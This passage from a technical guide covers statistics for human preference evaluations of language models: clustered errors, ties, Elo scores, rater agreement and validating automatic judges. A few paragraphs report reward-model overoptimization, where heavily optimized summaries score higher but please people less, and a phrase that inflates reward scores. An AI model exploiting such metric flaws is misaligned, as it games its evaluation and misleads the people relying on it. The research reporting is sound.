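where m is the number of judgments per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same prompt. A correlation of 0.4 means that two raters agree about 70% of the time, close to the agreement among InstructGPT's raters. With three raters, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8. The standard error grows by √1.8, and the interval becomes 50.7% to 61.3%. The 600 judgments are worth about 333 independent ones.

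When planning a study, researchers can multiply the sample size by the design effect, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does for benchmark questions grouped by subject. With this adjustment, detecting a 56% win rate takes about 1,316 judgments, or 439 prompts with three raters each.

After the evaluation, the analyst can compute the clustered standard error without estimating ρ. If every prompt has the same number of raters, it is the standard deviation of the model's 200 per-prompt win rates divided by √200. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for groups of unequal size. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

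### Clustering by rater

Judgments by the same rater are also correlated, because each rater has tastes that affect all of their votes. This correlation is usually smaller than the one between judgments of the same prompt, but there can be many more judgments per rater than per prompt. Suppose six people judge 100 different prompts each, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.03. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.03, or about 4, which doubles the width of the interval. With 60 people judging ten prompts each, the design effect is 1.27.

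Lee found that accounting for clustering by prompt made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena. Nearly every prompt had only one vote, however, so the check could hardly have shown an effect. It also does not rule out clustering by voter.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models to estimate the effect of ignoring raters, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Some of their data were social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation kept each batch and its raters together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

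A cluster bootstrap handles groups without a formula. For the example with 200 prompts, the analyst follows these steps:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judgments of each drawn prompt together, and calculate the win rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those win rates as the 95% interval.

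To account for raters as well, the analyst draws raters in the same way and counts each judgment by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. This doesn't work well with very few raters. *Video2World* (2026), which had three people compare interactive worlds built by coding agents, resampled only the source videos and says that its intervals apply to that group of raters. With so few raters, reporting each person's win rate separately also helps.

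A mixed model estimates both kinds of variation directly. For prompt i and rater j, it assumes

P(new model wins) = σ(μ + u_i + v_j)

where u_i is the effect of the prompt and v_j the effect of the rater, both drawn from normal distributions centered on zero. The test is whether μ differs from zero. This method copes well with uneven workloads and can include the response's position on the screen. One trap is that σ(μ) is the win rate for a typical prompt and rater. The average over all prompts and raters is closer to 50%, and that average is what most readers understand by a win rate.

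### More prompts or more raters

Collecting judgments on new prompts usually improves an estimate of the overall win rate more than collecting extra judgments on the same prompts. The table assumes that the win rate is 56%, that the within-prompt correlation is 0.4, and that no rater makes a large share of the judgments.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Judgments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
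| 200 | 1 | 200 | 49.1–62.9% |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 50.7–61.3% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 52.0–60.0% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 51.3–60.7% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 53.8–58.2% |

Six hundred prompts with one rater each give a narrower interval than 200 prompts with ten raters each, with less than a third as many judgments. Even with unlimited raters, 200 prompts would give an interval only as narrow as 500 prompts with one rater each, because adding raters does not reduce the error from sampling only 200 prompts.

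Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached the same conclusion for translation. They had three professional translators rate every system's version of 181 documents, then simulated smaller studies from those ratings. For a fixed budget, rankings were more likely to replicate when each item was rated once than when half as many items were rated twice. They also recommend giving raters equal workloads and having the same person rate every system's version of a document, which happens automatically in a pairwise comparison.

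Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 could be the best use of a fixed budget. They were studying how closely a model's ratings match people's ratings of each item, on subjects such as toxicity, which requires a good estimate of opinion on every item. An average win rate needs less precision on each prompt because errors on single prompts largely cancel out.

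Using more raters per prompt is therefore worthwhile when the claim is about individual prompts, such as that most people prefer the new model on 70% of them. It also makes sense when good prompts are scarce, such as questions that only a specialist can write. To measure agreement, researchers can have several people rate a random subset of prompts and collect one rating for each of the others. LLM judgments can also narrow the interval if researchers use human judgments to correct them.

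### Ties

Suppose 100 judgments produce 45 wins for the new model, 35 losses and 20 ties. A paper could report any of three win rates:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Count a tie as half a win | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |
| Drop ties | 45 / 80 | 56.25% |

The first figure looks like a loss, although the new model won more often than it lost. A reader can compare it with 50% only if there were no ties. The other two are reasonable. *ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to write peer reviews, counts ties as half a win. *WavAlign* (2026), on spoken dialogue, drops ties from its significance test but reports the percentages of wins, ties and losses. Papers should report those three percentages so that readers can calculate whichever win rate they want.

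How ties are handled affects the reported margin more than its significance. Dropping ties increases the margin but leaves fewer judgments, and in this example the lead is about 1.1 standard errors either way, well short of significance. Ties also affect how many judgments to collect, because the table of sample sizes counts only decisive ones. If 20% of judgments will be ties, a study that needs 731 decisive judgments has to collect about 914. Close comparisons produce more ties. In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, the median tie rate was 11% for all well-sampled pairs and 21% for those with margins of at most 10 points.

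Dropping ties can also change the mix of prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate prompts from 3,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A win rate that excludes ties therefore gives less weight to simple factual questions, on which both models may do equally well.

### Scores for several models

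With several models, researchers can fit one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the comparisons at once. They minimize the same penalty as for a reward model, but score each model instead of each response. They also fix one model's score at zero, since only the differences between scores matter.

Not every pair of models has to be compared directly, but a chain of comparisons must connect every pair, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes in its critique of Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, which change after each vote and so depend on the order of the votes. It switched to Bradley–Terry scores because they give better statistical estimates.

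Many papers convert the scores to a scale like the one used in chess. For a rating difference of d points,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%, and a 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. A 10-point lead means a win rate of 51.4%, which would take about 12,700 direct comparisons to confirm. The Elo formula uses powers of ten, whereas σ uses powers of e, so if a paper multiplies ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by 400, a 100-point lead means a win rate of only 56%. Papers should therefore report the conversion they used.

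The calculation also needs a rule for ties. Chatbot Arena counts each win twice and each tie as one win and one loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). This is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win, but software that treats the doubled votes as separate judgments will make the intervals too narrow. In the example with 20 ties, the lead is 35 points if ties count as half a win and 44 if they are dropped. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes alternatives that give ties their own probability, which rises as the two scores get closer.

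The intervals have to account for clustering, as they do for a single win rate. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals from four models, with six pairs for each of 200 sets of background papers. Resampling whole sets instead of single pairs made the intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the ranking.

Giving each model a single score can also misstate how often it beats a similar model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Votes between versions of the same model were also more one-sided than the scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues think this happens because similar responses differ in only a few details, so matters of taste largely cancel out.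 A smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025 suggested the same pattern. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but a lab comparing a new version of a model with the old one should report the direct win rate.

### Many comparisons and inconsistent orders

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's version, which *SFT-TA* (2025) uses for several win rates, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

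Correcting for 45 tests roughly doubles the number of judgments needed per pair. Researchers who care about one comparison can avoid this by naming it in advance and presenting the others as exploratory. The same problem arises when researchers test many criteria, languages or prompt types and highlight the best result.

Chatbot Arena widens its intervals so that all the scores are likely to lie within them at once. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models that the votes can't separate may share a rank. Shared ranks are useful because a few votes can change the order at the top. Huang and colleagues changed which model ranked first by removing 0.003% of the votes. They searched for the most influential votes to remove, so this is a worst case, but it suggests that the top two models were practically tied.

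If raters choose among more than two responses at once, the chance level falls below 50%. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) asked 107 people to choose among responses from four training methods. Its method won 39.1% of choices on one dataset, with an interval of 29.9% to 48.3%. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but it doesn't show that most people would prefer the method to any particular rival.

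Sometimes no ranking fits the votes. Suppose raters rank the models A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a win rate of 67%, even though raters are consistent on every prompt. Bradley–Terry would give all three models the same score, which would hide this cycle.

Such cycles seem to have little effect in practice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzed 15,001 decisive votes among 32 Chatbot Arena models and split the results into a part that scores can explain and a circular part. The circular part was 4.2% of the total, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. The difference is statistically significant but has little effect on predicted win rates. There can also be a clear winner without a complete ranking. In the older Chatbot Arena votes used by *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification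 using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but the results did not fit a consistent ranking of all of them. A paper that compares several models should therefore report the win rate and number of judgments for every pair next to the scores, so that readers can check where the win rates and scores disagree.

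## Agreement between raters

A win rate averages over judgments, so it can't show whether raters agreed about individual prompts. If a model wins 60% of judgments, all the raters may have preferred it on the same 60% of prompts, or they may have split three to two on every prompt. Papers therefore often report inter-rater agreement too.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but flatters the raters, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes several coefficients that correct for this. Most have the form

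κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who judge the same items. P_e, the agreement expected by chance, depends on how often each rater uses each answer. If both choose each of two options half the time, P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With that P_e, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training raters would give a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.45.

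Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs that agree. With three raters and two options, a unanimous vote scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. P_o is the average of these scores over all items, and P_e is calculated from how often the whole group used each answer. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different items.

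Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o measures how much the raters disagreed, and D_e how much they would disagree by chance. Alpha allows for missing ratings and can treat some disagreements as larger than others. For two raters with unordered answers and no missing ratings, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because alpha pools the raters' answers to estimate chance agreement. James describes the two as equivalent in this case.

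| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters judge every item, with unordered answers | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters judge every item on a graded scale | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses |
| Every item has the same number of raters | Fleiss' kappa |
| The number of raters varies, or several raters use a graded scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Several raters give numerical scores, and the analyst averages them | Intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the items |
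| Nearly all answers fall in one category | Gwet's AC1, with the raw counts |

On a five-point preference scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" are two steps apart, and so are "A is much better" and "about equal". Only the first pair of answers favors opposite sides, but a distance based on steps treats both pairs alike. It therefore helps to also report how often raters chose the same side.

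### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Chance-corrected measures such as kappa can be misleading when one answer dominates. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants correctly decide when to apply a user's remembered preferences. Two people judged whether each of 200 pairs of test situations was a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. The agreement expected by chance was also 99.5% (1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005), so kappa was 0.

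On another question, which covered 400 situations, the two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, with a kappa of −0.010. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. On a third question both accepted everything, so kappa is undefined (0/0). These values don't mean the annotators were careless, because there were too few rejections to show whether two people would reject the same items. AC1 would be about 0.99 for the 200 pairs, but it is no better as evidence on that point. The counts of 200 and 199 are more informative than either coefficient.

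A preference evaluation can have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a model wins 85% of judgments and two raters agree on 80% of pairs. If the analyst codes each judgment by the winning system, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%, and kappa is 0.22. If the analyst instead numbers the two responses to each prompt 1 and 2 at random and codes each judgment by the winning number, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.60.

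The lower figure measures whether raters agree on which prompts the model lost, beyond the agreement its overall lead would produce. It is also roughly the within-prompt correlation needed for the design effect. The higher figure measures whether raters agree on which response is better, which is probably what most readers have in mind. Researchers who report kappa for a lopsided comparison should say how they coded the answers.

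### Typical levels

Whenever Stiennon and colleagues (2020) measured agreement in their work on summaries, they left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. On pairs of summaries written by a single model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Across the whole project, raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient raters judged the hardest pairs, and about 85% of the time when the most proficient judged the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same feedback-trained model, and the easiest were a human summary and one from a model trained only to imitate. Both skill and difficulty varied across this range, but difficulty probably explains most of it, because the researchers' agreement with each other also rose from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 80%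 on the easiest.

When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, but their judgments were no longer independent, since one researcher may have persuaded another. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The project still usually collected one judgment per pair to cover more pairs.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of agreement on much longer texts. Three experts, from a pool of 16 people with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Raw agreement was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, with a 95% interval of 0.412 to 0.444. Kappa ranged from 0.348 for the arts to 0.503 for law and regulation, where claims are easier to verify.

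Lv and colleagues call 0.428 "moderate", using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. James warns that not all researchers accept such thresholds. The thresholds also don't account for how close in quality the responses were. Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns less from easy pairs. The same experts would presumably have agreed more often if half the pairs had included a bad report.

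### Does agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Lv and colleagues also make the common mistake of setting the bound too low when they describe the 71.4% as a "practical upper bound" for models trained on their labels. When two raters disagree, either of them may have departed from the majority view, but a model that always predicts the majority view disagrees with a rater only when the rater departs from it. Their own model writes scoring criteria for each question, and scoring with those criteria picked the experts' preferred report in 65.7% of test pairs. They compare this with the 71.4% and conclude that the model has closed most of the gap.

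Suppose each rater matches the majority view of all such raters with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters then agree if both match it or both depart from it:

P(agreement) = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.714 gives q ≈ 0.83, so a perfect predictor would match a single rater about 83% of the time. It would match the majority of three raters whenever at least two of them held the majority view:

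q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.92

The test labels in this study were majority votes, so the relevant ceiling is about 92%, and a model at 65.7% is far below it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from the same relationship between agreement and accuracy, where researchers can observe only agreement.

The calculation assumes that q is the same for every item, which is unlikely. At the opposite extreme, all raters agree on 43% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Agreement is still 71.4%, but no predictor can do better than chance on the divided pairs, so even the best one would match a single rater, or a majority of three, only 71.4% of the time. The ceiling for matching a single rater therefore lies between 71.4% and 83%, and for a majority of three between 71.4% and 92%.

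Three raters per item can't narrow this range, because votes would be unanimous on 57% of pairs at either extreme. A fourth rater would help, because votes would split two to two on about 12% of pairs if q were constant and on about 21% at the other extreme.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with people mostly on the texts that also divided people, so q varies. But the summary project's figures suggest it may not vary enough to lower the ceiling much. If q were constant, 72% agreement would imply that a majority of three raters matches a researcher about 78% of the time. If all disagreement came from evenly divided pairs, voting would not help and the figure would stay at 72%. The measured figure was 77%, much closer to the prediction for constant q. This check is rough because the measured rates are uncertain by a few points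 and the researchers may not have shared the raters' majority view.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test the claim that agreement between raters limits how well a model can perform. Two simulated raters labeled each item at random, with probabilities that depended on a single variable, so some items were clear and others were nearly 50/50. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached a kappa of about 0.35 with the raters, compared with only 0.16 between the raters themselves. The paper also cites an earlier review, which found 20 real systems that had exceeded the agreement between their raters.

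The simulated model's accuracy could still be lower than the raters' agreement rate if the model lacked information they had used. Across simulations, models tended to perform better when raters agreed more. Low agreement is therefore a reason to expect lower accuracy, but the agreement rate is not an upper limit on accuracy. Even a model with the highest possible accuracy would only reproduce the majority's judgment, including any mistakes that most raters make.

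### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement has several common causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Raters' reasons show that they were answering different questions | Rewrite the instructions and run another pilot |
| Careless raters | A few people match everyone else at about the chance rate | Exclude them by a rule set in advance |
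| Near-identical responses | Ties and slight preferences are common | Offer a tie option and collect more prompts |
| Different tastes | Raters repeat their own choices but differ from each other | Report how opinion divides |

A few careless raters can lower agreement considerably. If careful raters agree 80% of the time and a fifth of the pool clicks at random, overall agreement falls to about 69%.

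Asking raters to judge some items twice helps separate inconsistency from differences in taste. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) recommend measuring raters' agreement with themselves as well as with each other, and found that language researchers very rarely report self-agreement. Two people with identical tastes can't be expected to agree with each other more often than each agrees with themselves. If raters repeat 80% of their own choices but match other raters only 70% of the time, the gap suggests that their tastes differ. If both rates are 70%, the raters may have the same tastes but apply them inconsistently. People were often inconsistent when they repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

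*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard these causes are to tell apart. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one by a model trained to reason at length and one by a counterpart without that training. They agreed only 53.9% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.070. The researchers attribute this to real differences in taste between readers faced with stories of similar quality, and offer several checks:

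- Median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, and raters kept a steady pace.
- Leaving out any one rater changed the overall win rate by at most 4.1 points.
- For six of the seven, the overall choice matched their own verdict on at least one specific quality, such as empathy or engagement, fairly well (kappa of 0.47 to 0.83).
- All seven raters agreed on three pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that they could recognize a clear difference.

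The last of these is weak evidence, because seven people tossing coins would be unanimous on about one pair in 60. The match between specific and overall verdicts is also weaker evidence than it looks, since someone who picks a favorite at random may then favor it on every quality. The students' individual results are better evidence that their tastes differed. One student preferred the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 36.7%, a gap too wide to attribute to chance with 60 judgments each. But the students had no tie option and did not judge any pair twice, so indifference may account for much of the remaining disagreement.

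When agreement is this low, a majority vote depends heavily on which raters took part. The reliability of an average over k raters is approximately kα / (1 + (k − 1)α). With an alpha of 0.07 and five raters, this gives 0.27, which matches the reported figure. An earlier study that used the same criteria on stories that varied more in quality reached 0.60. Reaching that level here would take about 20 raters per pair.

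### "Diverging Preferences" and what majority votes hide

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two public collections of human judgments, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref, which had four raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

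The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each collection, then labeled 50 more from each to test the list. A pair could have several causes. The most common was length, in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. Others included formatting (20% and 32%), requests that people could reasonably interpret in different ways (20% and 22%), and errors in the responses (14% and 24%).

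Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. Their evidence suggests this, but they inferred the causes by reading the responses, and the raters might have given other reasons. For example, if one response is long and the other short, a researcher could attribute the disagreement to length even when a rater misread the question. The study also didn't check whether raters would make the same choices again. The best evidence of real differences comes from pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, which make up a little over a quarter of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and more than half in HelpSteer2.

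A majority vote removes differences between raters from the data because it records a three-to-two vote the same way as a unanimous one. This can even reverse a result. Suppose five raters judge 100 prompts. They prefer the new model three to two on 60 prompts and the baseline five to none on the other 40. The new model wins 60% of the majority votes but only 36% of the individual judgments (180 of 500).

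Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes gave one response a clear lead even when raters were divided. When the researchers used the gap between the scores of paired responses to guess which of two pairs had divided the raters, they were right slightly less than half the time. Training on every individual vote did not help. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, with correct guesses 62% of the time on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2.

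Raters often disagree more about individual prompts than about the overall ranking of models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared MultiPref's two groups of raters, ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. Two people from each group judged every pair of responses. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. When the raters within each group agreed, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out.

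The ranking's stability partly reflects how far apart the models were. Jha estimates that changing the group of raters would reorder a list of six models 28% of the time and a list of ten models spread over the same range 86% of the time. A stable ranking also does little to help anyone who uses the label on each pair, for example to train a reward model.

### What to report besides a coefficient

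A single kappa is hard to interpret because it depends on the raters, the pairs and how often each answer occurs. These additions allow readers to judge it:

- The raw agreement rate and the number of times raters gave each answer, including ties. Say whether the rate includes ties, because leaving them out usually raises it.
- A confidence interval, from resampling whole prompts. If two raters judge 200 pairs and agree on 72%, the interval is about 66% to 78%, and with balanced choices kappa could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.56.
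- The distribution of votes, such as the share of prompts with five-to-none, four-to-one and three-to-two splits. James also recommends reporting where raters diverge.
- Separate rates for different kinds of prompt, and for close and lopsided pairs of systems.
- How often raters repeated their own choices.
- Agreement before any discussion. If raters later settled their differences, report that rate separately.
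- Each rater's individual judgments, under anonymous codes. Jha had to abandon the same analysis on HelpSteer2 because the version used there contained only combined scores.

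## Checking automatic metrics against human judgments

Researchers can also measure agreement between a rater and an automatic metric. A metric that reliably matches people's choices can be used to compare thousands of pairs of responses cheaply, so a paper that relies on one should show how well it matches them. Researchers can count how often the metric's choice is the same as a rater's, compare how each ranks several systems, or compare the win rates each produces.

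A metric can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose raters compare each of systems A, B and C with the same baseline, and three metrics score the same pairs.

| | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 60% | 55% | 50% | |
| Metric 1 | 54% | 52% | 50% | 70% |
| Metric 2 | 52% | 55% | 58% | 90% |
| Metric 3 | 60% | 55% | 50% | about 51% |

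Metric 1 reverses the raters' choice on a random 30% of pairs. It ranks the systems correctly but pulls their win rates toward 50%. Metric 2 disagrees with the raters on only 10% of pairs, but most of its errors count against A or in favor of C, so it reverses the ranking. Metric 3 identifies each system by its style and picks it at a fixed rate, regardless of content. It gets every win rate right but can't distinguish good responses from bad ones, and it would be useless on a new system.

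Averaging over many pairs mostly cancels a metric's random errors but leaves systematic ones. Agreement with human judgments on single items therefore matters most when the metric is used to label single items, for example to train a reward model. For a claim that people prefer a new model, it matters more whether the metric's errors favor one of the models being compared.

### ROUGE and the reward model

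Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries that a single model had written at the same temperature, so a metric couldn't do well just by giving higher scores to the better system's summaries. The table gives the share of pairs on which each method matched a rater's preference.

| Method | Imitation model, Reddit | Feedback-trained model, Reddit | Imitation model, news |
|---|---|---|---|
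| Another rater | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| Larger reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Picking the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Probability under the larger imitation model | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

On the feedback-trained model's summaries, ROUGE predicted raters' preferences no better than chance, and picking the longer summary did better. These pairs were harder to judge, since raters also agreed with each other less often, 60.4% of the time. The reward model still matched raters 62% of the time, but it is unclear whether it was as good as another rater, because the 60.4% figure has a standard error of almost six points.

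ROUGE also ranked the systems wrongly, scoring the feedback-trained models slightly below the imitation models on Reddit posts, although raters clearly preferred the feedback-trained ones. A researcher who had validated ROUGE on the older models would have found that it weakly predicted human preferences, then used it on a model where it did not predict them at all. A metric therefore needs validation on outputs from the models under test, and again whenever those models change substantially.

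Agreement rates can also miss specific weaknesses. Stiennon and colleagues looked for these by testing reward models on pairs in which one summary was better by design. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When people had edited a summary to improve it, the model favored longer edited versions as often as raters did, but favored shorter ones only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for raters.

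On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a summary raised the smaller reward model's score about 66% of the time, although people there aren't asking for advice. Tests like this take little effort and can expose a trick that a language model might learn during training.

### Optimizing against a metric

As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty on their summarization models, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters liked the summaries better at first and then less. The most heavily optimized summaries were long and odd, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

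The researchers also tried a simpler method: drawing up to 2,048 summaries from one model and keeping the one that scored highest. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selecting by a reward model, and at a much lower level of human preference. Raters judged summaries from selection and reinforcement learning to be similar in quality when the average reward was the same. The risk therefore also applies to anyone who uses a metric to choose the best response or the best version of a model, because this also optimizes against the metric.

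This happens because the highest scores go partly to good responses and partly to responses that the metric overrates. The harder a developer searches for high scores, the more overrated responses turn up. A metric with no overall bias before training can therefore become biased on the trained model's outputs. For this reason, neither the reward used in training nor an LLM judge that supplied the training preferences can also serve as the test.

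### DPO's human study

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model-generated summaries with human-written ones. It chose DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and those of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, about 57% of the time. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 they used is long obsolete, but how they checked its judgments is still instructive.

The researchers recruited 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors with a technical background, mostly in computer science. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs of summaries in an online survey, and the researchers excluded one person who finished late from the analysis. Each pair compared a summary from one of three systems with one from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting. The three systems were DPO, a model trained only to imitate human summaries (SFT), and PPO at temperature 1, which was expected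 to do badly. Two people judged each of the 150 DPO pairs and 100 pairs with PPO at temperature 1, and one person judged each of the 125 SFT pairs. The survey discouraged the answer "I can't tell", and the researchers dropped the roughly 1% of judgments that used it.

GPT-4 judged the summaries using two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points of the post. The concise prompt added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and be "both precise and concise". The researchers wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

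| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Agreement, simple prompt and humans | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement, concise prompt and humans | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between humans | 65% | not measured | 87% |

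Rafailov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable proxy for human judges because it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. In the DPO comparison, it agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with each other, under both prompts. But with the simple prompt, GPT-4's win rate for DPO was 11 points lower than the human win rate, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's outputs to DPO's more often than not.

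A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of judgments in which the human chose DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO, and b the share in which the reverse happened. Then

a + b = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

a − b = 0.58 − 0.47 = 0.11

so a is 20.5% and b is 9.5%. When GPT-4 and a human disagreed, GPT-4 was about twice as likely to be the one that chose PPO. With the concise prompt, the shares were 18.5% and 14.5%. GPT-4 disagreed with people slightly more often, but its errors were more balanced, so its win rate was closer to theirs.

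Disagreement between two humans has no such effect. If researchers assign raters at random, neither human is systematically harder on DPO, so their differences tend to cancel out in the average. Agreement between humans is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a metric is biased. The gap between two win rates can't exceed the disagreement rate, but at 70% agreement it can still reach 30 points. In the SFT comparison, the simple prompt had higher agreement (77%) than in the DPO comparison, but also a larger gap (16 points).

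The study was small, so these figures are rough. Accounting for two judgments per pair, the 95% intervals are about 52% to 64% for the human win rate and 4 to 18 points for the 11-point gap. The 4-point gap with the concise prompt could be due to chance.

GPT-4 came closer to the raters' win rates with the concise prompt, even though the raters were asked the same question as in the simple prompt. The researchers chose the concise prompt for their main results partly because of this study. That was sensible, but it means the same judgments can't serve as an independent check of the prompt. The problem is minor with two prompts, but someone who tries 50 should choose one using one set of human judgments and test it on another.

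The study also covered only summaries. Rafailov and colleagues judged their chatbot results with a third GPT-4 prompt and report no human check of it. In one example they print, the DPO model was asked for 7 plus 2 and answered nine before rambling, while the reference response said 11. GPT-4 wrongly chose the reference and called it accurate.

### Ranking whole systems

LLM judges are often used to build leaderboards, where the order of the systems matters more than any single verdict. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rank 18 models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts filtered from users' requests, the correlation was 0.94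 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.93 with the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

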